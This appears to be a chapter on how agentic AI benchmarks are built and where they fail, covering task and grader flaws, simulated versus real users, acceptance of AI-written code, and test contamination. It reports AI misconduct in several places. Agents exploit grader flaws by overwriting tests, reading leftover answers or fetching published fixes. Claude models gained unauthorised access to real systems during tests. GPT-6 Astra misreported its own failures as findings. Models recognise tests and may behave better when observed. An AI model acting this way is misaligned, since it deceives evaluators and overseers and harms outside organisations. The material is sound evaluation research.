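WebArena runs on the evaluator's own machines. It consists of a shop, a forum, a site for managing software projects, a content-management system and a map, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The sites use open-source software that also runs many real sites, with data imported from real counterparts. In one task, the agent must find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan an efficient route between them and add it to a file in the right software project. The sites' design can't change during a test, but this also means the agent isn't tested on the pop-ups and changing layouts of the live web.

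People completed only about 78% of WebArena's tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) takes this as a sign that many tasks are impossible, although people also make mistakes on possible ones. *WebATLAS* uses WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks. Newer work such as *WebAnything* reports scores on a later revision, WebArena-Verified.

*OSWorld* (2024) is more realistic because the agent works with an entire desktop and must move between applications. According to *Agent S* (2024), these include LibreOffice, a browser and an email program. The agent controls them with a mouse and keyboard. The tasks come partly from forums and tutorials, and each has its own hand-written grading script, according to *AgentStore* (2024). In June, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 78.7% for GPT-5.5 on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic's figures aren't directly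 comparable with its earlier ones because a repaired zoom tool and a higher token limit raised them.

According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The container is a sealed-off copy of a computer system that an evaluator can create and discard as needed. The tasks range from repairing software to training models. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that such tasks often differ from what developers do every day, so a high score may be weak evidence that a model can do routine jobs.

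Even containers don't guarantee repeatability. Terminal-Bench (2026) had to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine relied on something online that had changed since release. Eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that contradicted the tests, including one that asked for code in one database language and tested for another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher on the repaired version.

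Terminal-Bench versions 3.0 and 4.0, from July and August 2026, use a new, harder set of tasks. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% on version 2.1 in its pre-release test and at 52.0% on version 4.0, so a score means little without the version number. Evaluators can now tell from the numbering how to treat old results. If the first digit changes, they must rerun the models. If the second changes, they need only regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, the old scores still stand.

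Running these tests can be expensive. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists one run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 that cost $9,600 and scored 12.4%, and another, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, that cost $1,300 and scored 11.2%. If each run made five attempts per task, an attempt cost about $29 in the first run and $4 in the second. One attempt at a τ-bench retail task cost about 61 cents in 2024, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. Desktop tasks should cost more per step than terminal tasks of similar length, since they require running a full desktop and processing screenshots. All three environments also need repairs, because each additional piece of realistic software can break or change.

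### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Some faults in an environment let an agent pass without the ability that the benchmark is supposed to test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist for finding them. They break the inference from a score to an ability into two links:

agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader records a pass

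The first link is task validity, which fails if the agent can complete the task by a shortcut or can't complete it at all because something is broken. The second is outcome validity, which fails if the grader passes bad work or rejects good work. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, including whether the makers estimate how much known flaws affect the scores.

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 benchmarks that leading developers use or that have won academic awards. They then assessed ten in detail, which were SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, MLE-bench, Cybench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. These are the errors that they measured:

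| Benchmark | Flaw | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On some tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some answers need only contain a certain piece of text | An agent that prints the whole database scores 40% |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and sometimes accepts an empty reply | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
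| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting each benchmark's flaw, not how much the flaw inflated the scores of ordinary agents. GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing, so it must have failed some tasks by making changes it should have refused. When it left the database unchanged, it may have understood the rules and deserved the credit. The final database is the same whether an agent correctly refused a request or simply did nothing, but checking whether the agent explained the refusal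 could distinguish the two.

The KernelBench figure concerns programs that models actually wrote and that wrongly passed. The OSWorld figure also comes from a real agent, but it looks like a worst case. Thirteen of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) had broken, so working versions would have raised the agent's score by 28 points only if it had passed all 13.

The distinction between task validity and outcome validity helps in deciding what to repair, but it isn't always clear. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as their example of poor task validity, then list the same flaw as a violation of two checks on outcomes. Either description leads to a sensible repair. The benchmark's makers could require an explanation from the agent, or combine each forbidden request with a permitted one so that doing nothing always fails.

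The checklist also recommends simple trials, such as running a program that carries out the reference solution and looking for tasks that agents always pass or always fail. Zhu and colleagues tried this on CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit known security holes in websites. Agents always succeeded at one type of attack, which led the team to a faulty check. Another check gave credit whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. The team estimated that the repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' abilities by 33 percentage points.

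### Isolation and reset

The checklist requires evaluators to clear everything left from one attempt before the next begins. If a harness ran Rossi's task twice without restoring the database, the order would already be marked "exchange requested" when the second attempt began, and even a perfect agent would fail. Metrics like pass^k, which measure whether an agent succeeds every time, would then be meaningless. Leftovers can also help an agent. KernelBench did not clear the correct answers from the graphics processor's memory, and some programs passed by reading them there.

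Agents must also have no access to the answers or the grader while they work. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace the files inside without knowing the password. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has used two containers. The agent works in one, and when it finishes, the harness copies its files into the other, where the tests run. The saved files also let the team regrade old attempts after correcting a test. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark on improving scientific models, also keeps its test data away from the agent and has a separate agent compute the score.

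Evaluators disagree about whether agents should have internet access. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark makers to freeze the environment at release and avoid websites that change. Terminal-Bench has allowed internet access since version 3.0, because its developers want to test agents with their full set of tools. They tell agents not to look for solutions online and call this "surprisingly effective". But the instruction can't be enough for every model, since Liu and Han had to block access after some models fetched published fixes. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also dropped two tasks whose solutions had become public. Internet access seems reasonable for tasks that nobody could do without looking things up, but evaluators then have to check the logs for copied answers.

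Isolation also protects people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet in those three cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had reported a fourth incident by September.

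## Do results carry over to real users and real work?

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer Yusuf Rossi, so the score shows how well an agent serves a language model. To find out how far the score applies to people, researchers have had people play the customers while keeping the tasks, the agent and the grader the same. Researchers have made similar comparisons for software and office work, where they ask whether someone would accept the result.

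### People in place of simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The 77.8% figure is the highest of 31 results, so luck probably raised it a little, but the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

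Simulated customers also talk differently. These are the shares of customers' messages with certain features when GPT-4o or a person played the customer:

| Feature of the message | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switches to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers often give their full name, email address and order number at once, while a real person might only ask for help with a return. Real people are also more willing to complain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode".

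That is plausible, but their own data suggest that a simulator that sounds more human does not necessarily produce more realistic success rates. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, at each level, compared the agent's success rate with each simulator to its success rate with people. GPT-4o's average gap was 9.6 percentage points, barely more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people, although its style was among the least human. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the participants, some of its habits became more like theirs, but its average gap grew from 18 to 29 points in a trial on 50 tasks.

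A lower success rate isn't always more realistic, either. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions given to customers. People can have the same trouble. In a second study, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers.

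Participants in both studies played a role from written instructions. Someone returning their own keyboard is unlikely to forget which keyboard it was, so the human success rates may underestimate how often real customers would succeed. But real customers may be angrier, or want things that no task writer thought of.

### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had passed in all five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With human participants in the United States, it was 45.2%, which looks close.

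The average combines larger errors in opposite directions. With human users, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed, but in only 39.0% of attempts at the tasks it had passed three times out of five. Part of the first difference probably comes from how the team chose the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will still fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so the agent may have failed some of these tasks every time by chance.

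The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, by their own description. The agent's success rate differed between them:

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

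The overall difference remained statistically significant after the team controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The figure for the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers comes from only 22 people. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

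The agent took the right action with the wrong details more often for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2%). The study doesn't establish whether the agent misunderstood them or the groups carried out the instructions differently. Either way, a benchmark with one simulated customer gives a single success rate, which can't show whether the agent serves some people worse than others.

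The choice of simulator also affects scores. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Scores obtained with different simulators are therefore not comparable, even if the rest of the harness is the same.

### What customers thought of the service

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations that the automatic grader had marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% to be successes. Of those it had marked as successes, they judged 67% to be successes and 33% to be failures or only partial successes. The grader's verdict therefore gave almost no information about the customer's.

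The grader may still be right, because customers can't see the shop's database and may not notice that the agent refunded $3.17 instead of $16.63. They may also be pleased with an agent that breaks the shop's rules in their favour. If a participant asked for the wrong item and the agent supplied it, the grader would fail the conversation even though the participant had reason to be satisfied. Zhu and colleagues had also found that some tasks in this version of τ-bench had faulty graders. The database check measures whether the agent did what the shop wanted, so a company that also cares whether customers will come back has to ask them.

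A language model can't reliably fill in the survey in place of people. When GPT-5.1 did so, its ratings were slightly lower than people's for task completion but much higher for the experience. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, more than half the scale.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified accepts a model's fix to a software project if the project's automated tests pass. In practice, a maintainer decides whether a proposed change becomes part of the project. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models on 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change.

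The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of tasks on average. The share that maintainers would accept was 35 percentage points lower before the adjustment and 24 points lower after it, so roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have failed review, even allowing for the maintainers' strictness. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The 68% has a margin of about 13 points either way, so an adjusted score of 50% could be anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

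Some rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's style. Others broke something else in the project or didn't fix the original fault. Better instructions might prevent the problems with verbosity and style, and METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, which made it artificial.

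An earlier METR comparison used 18 much larger tasks. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found none of its work ready to merge. The sample is tiny and covers one model, but it suggests that the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may widen as tasks grow. The later study includes no models released after 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

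### Developers with and without AI

Those studies compare the output of models working alone. METR's randomised trial, published in July 2025, tested whether AI made people faster. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand, they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

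The slowdown surprised many experts because leading models could at the time complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, according to METR. The merge study makes it somewhat less surprising, since a programmer who receives code that passes its tests but would fail review has to read it, find the problems and repair them. Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence of what the tools did for these programmers in early 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about beginners, unfamiliar projects or later tools.

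In METR's February 2026 update, by contrast, programmers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR also considered the estimates unreliable, because many programmers withheld tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. AI presumably helps a lot with those tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

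### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI can compare models' work with that of its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round of tests, in October. That round covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric of what Epoch AI expects from an employee, and a model's score was the share of these expectations that its work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

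In October, the hand grading and the Epoch Capabilities Index gave similar results for the two leading models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 65% in the hand grading. Their index scores were 166 and 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

A month later, index scores and results on real work didn't match. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others. The two roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

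A model that averages two-thirds of the points may not be able to do two-thirds of the job, because the points it earns may be the easy ones and someone still has to find its mistakes. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than one who had no write-up. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

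The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch AI had begun to automate that work. If Epoch AI removes tasks when a model can do them, the remaining set will always look hard, and the result is weak evidence of what share of Epoch AI's work a model could do. The study also covers only one small employer, whose work is mostly research.

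The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a client would accept the model's product, using a paid professional's version as the standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had a stronger harness, so not all of the increase comes from the models. GDPval also uses human work as the standard but gives a very different impression of how much work models can do, since Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached 47.6% on it in 2025.

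### When a model recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that a model acts the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. This assumption is weakest for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its user when honesty would put it at a disadvantage. Recognising a test doesn't enable a model to produce a correct proof, but a model that recognises one can be honest until the test ends. The same pattern would appear, without any plan to mislead, in a model that had learned during training to answer test-like prompts with special care.

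Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of test conversations. Let *t* be its rate of bad behaviour in those and *r* its rate in conversations that it takes to be real. Then

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r

Suppose model A recognises 80% of tests as tests. It misbehaves in 1% of those and in 10% of conversations that seem real, so its measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. Model B misbehaves 5% of the time, whether or not it recognises a test. Model A looks safer in the test, but it would misbehave twice as often as model B in real use.

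The simplest way to measure whether models recognize tests is to ask them. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both the model and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise.

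A second method is to search test transcripts for remarks by the model that it may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in September 2025, reports such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its behaviour. The 13% isn't comparable with the 0.83, which describes an ability rather than how often a model mentioned the subject in one set of tests.

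Neither method shows whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. To find out, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising a test, then reran some of the tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, although changing a model's internal activity can have side effects unrelated to recognition.

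Test recognition can also limit what testers learn. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, outside testers at Apollo Research saw no serious misalignment in early trials. However, the model's responses identified the trials as tests so often that the testers doubted they could learn much without substantial further experiments. An obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. More lifelike simulated users could help, since the over-polite customer with an order number ready might itself be a clue.

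### If a benchmark only has to rank models

One reply to most of this evidence is that a benchmark only needs to give better models higher scores and track their improvement, even if it doesn't predict how they will perform at work. METR says that its merge study is no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly expect models to become more useful in practice as scores rise on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark of office work. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that a model could take over a whole profession.

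The reply works well for large differences, where rankings tend to be stable across benchmarks. It works less well for close competitors, which buyers most often need help choosing between. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automatic tests on 60, 61 and 63 of METR's 95 tasks, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. The November result from Epoch AI is another case where models nearly tied on benchmarks but differed greatly at work.

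The studies of simulated users can't show whether agents would rank the same with real people, because Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, and Zhou and colleagues tested only one in their study with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people repeat a smaller set of tasks, covering each domain and both easy and hard cases, and that the benchmark's makers report whether the ranking stays the same.

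The evidence on trends is weak. In METR's data, the adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the approval rate rose faster than the test score. These data don't justify concluding either that benchmarks exaggerate progress or that they track it correctly.

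Usefulness also needn't rise steadily with scores. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task behind the 65% average if an employee had submitted it. Such drafts can still save time, but the larger benefit comes when a model does a task well enough that nobody has to check its work, as happened with the charts.

Some decisions depend on a model's absolute performance. A shop that wants to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs to know how often it will get them wrong, not just that it is the best of five agents. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know more than its safety rank, since the safest of three models may still be unsafe.

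## Leakage of test items: controlled experiments and memory probes

A model that does well on τ-bench can normally do the benchmark's tasks, though it may do worse with real customers. But a high score doesn't show that a model can do the tasks if it saw the answers during training. Most benchmark items are public, and language models train on much of the public web, so a model may have read a question and its answer before anyone tests it. Researchers call this contamination, or leakage. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it usually happens. People copy a public test set into code repositories, forums and other datasets within months of its release, and developers pick up the copies when they collect text from the web.

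Contamination is easy to confuse with two other practices. One is tuning a model towards a benchmark without using its items, which critics call "benchmaxxing", and the other is looking up answers during the test. A contaminated model was trained on the problem about Peter's popsicles and its answer, so it can write 7 without adding anything up. A tuned model was never trained on that problem, but it was trained on thousands of similar ones about shops and prices, with solutions that all end in hash signs and a number. A model that looks up the answer searches the web during the test and finds the published GSM8K file.

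Contamination raises the score only on the items that leaked. If a model's true success rate is *p* and it remembers the answers to a share *c* of the items, then

score = (1 − c) × p + c

so a model with a true rate of 60% that remembers a fifth of the answers scores 68%. Tuning can raise the score on every item, and part of the gain is real, because practice on school arithmetic does improve school arithmetic. The danger is that someone reads the higher score as better reasoning in general. Looking up answers depends on the harness more than on the model's training. Naman Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that one Claude model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Blocking the internet isn't always enough to prevent this, because the fix may also be in the project's saved history, as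 CAIS points out.

### Putting the test into the training data

Outsiders can't easily tell how much leakage contributes to a commercial model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own models and leaked the test on purpose. They used MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into ordinary web text and trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. They also had to repair the grading software, which had been marking about 30% of the reference solutions wrong.

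Up to 10 copies of the test problems in the training data made little difference to the score, but around 100 copies raised it to the ceiling. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, or changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change eliminated the gain, and even heavily contaminated models scored no more than 0.04%. The models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics they could apply to other problems.

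This is good evidence of causation because the researchers chose the number of copies and kept the rest of the set-up the same. A comparison of existing models would be weaker evidence, since a developer who collects more copies of a test may also collect more data overall. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, but a rise from almost nothing to the ceiling is far too large to be noise.

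The threshold of 100 copies is much harder to apply to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text, compared with roughly a fifth for the smallest model. Reaching 2% of a 10-trillion-token training set would take more than 140,000 copies, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the share of the text can't be the only factor. The small models could also rely only on memory, whereas a large model that can nearly solve a problem might need only a faint memory of the answer to get it right.

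Contamination affected the models' predictions before it affected their scores. The researchers measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. They fitted the curve

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training and E is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power. With clean data, E was 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than that, including those that had seen a single copy, and with 316 copies E fell to 0.035. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy can be worth more than unlimited computing power, if the curve holds indefinitely. It probably doesn't. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 3%, and any model that can actually solve MATH problems should do far better.

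Further training can weaken a model's memory of a leaked test. Training contaminated models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it fresh, made them worse at predicting the test solutions. Extra training on MATH's official practice problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more. The same training improved predictions on altered problems in 14 of 17 conditions, so the contaminated models were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting the answers. A falling score after extra training can therefore be a good sign. Because commercial models get a lot of further training, a test that leaked early in training may add little to the final score.

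The researchers also found that sampling temperature may help distinguish memorization from skill. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the score at low contamination, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. A model that recites a solution has to get nearly every token right. With a 99% chance per token, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one only 2% of the time. A model that can solve the problem can still reach the answer after producing an unexpected word. But a model that has memorized just the final answer would be much less sensitive to temperature, so passing this check doesn't prove that a score is free of contamination.

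### Fresh copies of an old test

Another method, which needs no access to the training data, is to write new items that closely match the old ones and check whether models do worse on them. In 2024 a team at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, commissioning more than 1,000 new school math problems, called GSM1k. They checked that the two sets were similar in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 13% drop for a Mistral model, although the largest drop in a later version of the GSM1k study was 8%. The strongest models of the time did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization explains part of the difference.

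Gavin Lo and Justin Lo applied a similar idea to programming agents in MaxxBench (October 2026). They started with DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, and changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 of them, for example by demanding lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models in a single harness:

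| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks solved | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Modified tasks solved | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain drops this large in both models, though the 2.5-point difference between the drops means very little. The models kept about four fifths of their scores, so they can't have been relying mainly on word-for-word memory. In the MATH experiment, where the models had only memory to rely on, small changes reduced their scores to nothing.

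Models may score lower on the modified tasks because they partly remember the originals, such as which file to edit, or because their skill is too narrow to handle an unusual requirement. The modified tasks may also be harder, since an extra rule about filenames is one more thing to get wrong, even for a programmer who has never seen the original task. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributed lower scores on a rebuilt ImageNet test set to slightly harder images rather than to tuning on the original ones.

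Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out could separate these explanations. Such a model can't have seen the tasks, so if it also lost about 13 points, the modifications would be the cause. Comparing how often programmers solve each version would serve the same purpose, as human solving rates did for GSM1k. Without such a comparison, a drop on modified tasks shows that the score doesn't carry over to small variations, but not why.

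### Models that recite the test

If a model writes out a test question that wasn't in its prompt, it was very likely trained on that question. Qin and colleagues looked for this in four base models, which continue a text and haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but let it keep writing after it had answered. They then compared the additional text with the rest of the test.

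After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next four in order, including their reference solutions and a typo, "examble", in one of them. After a question from OpenBookQA, a test of basic science, it wrote 15 more items, 14 of which matched the test completely.

The team counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the code had to be the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked equally well didn't count. They also didn't count the current question or the solved examples in the prompt.

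They applied this rule to 20 benchmarks. They also recalculated the models' scores from ordinary test runs, marking every leaked item wrong:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items reproduced | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items reproduced | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items reproduced | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
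| GPQA items reproduced | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The reproduced items are very strong evidence that test material was in its training data, but the adjusted score probably understates its ability, because a model that remembers an item may also be able to solve it. In the earlier example, a model with a true rate of 60% scored 68% because it remembered a fifth of the answers. Marking those items wrong would give it 48%, which is further from its true rate than the inflated score.

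The published scores also show how well ERNIE did on the items it hadn't reproduced:

| Benchmark | Score on reproduced items | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 92% | about 86% |
| GPQA | 76% | 50% |

Leakage seems to have helped ERNIE a lot on GPQA. Its 50% on the items it did not reproduce is about what DeepSeek and MiMo scored on the whole test. On OpenBookQA and GSM8K the difference is small. If the reproduced items are left out of all 20 benchmarks instead of being marked wrong, ERNIE averages about 84 and stays in first place.

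That figure is probably too high, because the other items may also have leaked. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but its reference solutions are often written differently. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% of the items met the strict rule, so it kept most of its score on that benchmark. If reproducing the question alone counts as leakage, ERNIE's adjusted average drops further, to 60.93. These results show that ERNIE's score is contaminated, but its true ability remains very uncertain.

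The strict rule can also produce false matches. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often work out the other. All four models "reproduced" between 12% and 15% of it. Qin and colleagues say that these matches aren't evidence of leakage, but still mark them wrong. These matches account for about a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3.

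A model that reproduces no test items may still have been trained on them. It may have learned the answers without being able to recite the questions, or it may need a different prompt. The method also works better on base models than on finished assistants, which normally stop after answering. More specific questions can work on assistants, and OpenAI found in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that several leading models could recall SWE-bench solutions.

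### Rules that only the hidden tests contain

An agent's work on a task can also reveal what it remembers. In November 2026 Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a report on Terminal-Bench, which hides its tests from the agents. According to Qin and colleagues, the report found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that existed only in those tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the experimenters edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

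Qin and colleagues repeated part of the work on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using a judge model to look for hidden rules in what the agents wrote. They found possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When they asked the models to list their instructions and wrote the start of the reasoning for them, the counts were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

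One task asks the agent to harmonise a melody for four voices in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A model could guess some of this because choirs have fairly standard ranges. The older model's 6 matching tasks roughly indicate how often guesses or mistakes by the judge produce a match, and 6 is well below 34. The edited tasks are stronger evidence, because a model that was only guessing what a sensible test would check should have followed the new instructions.

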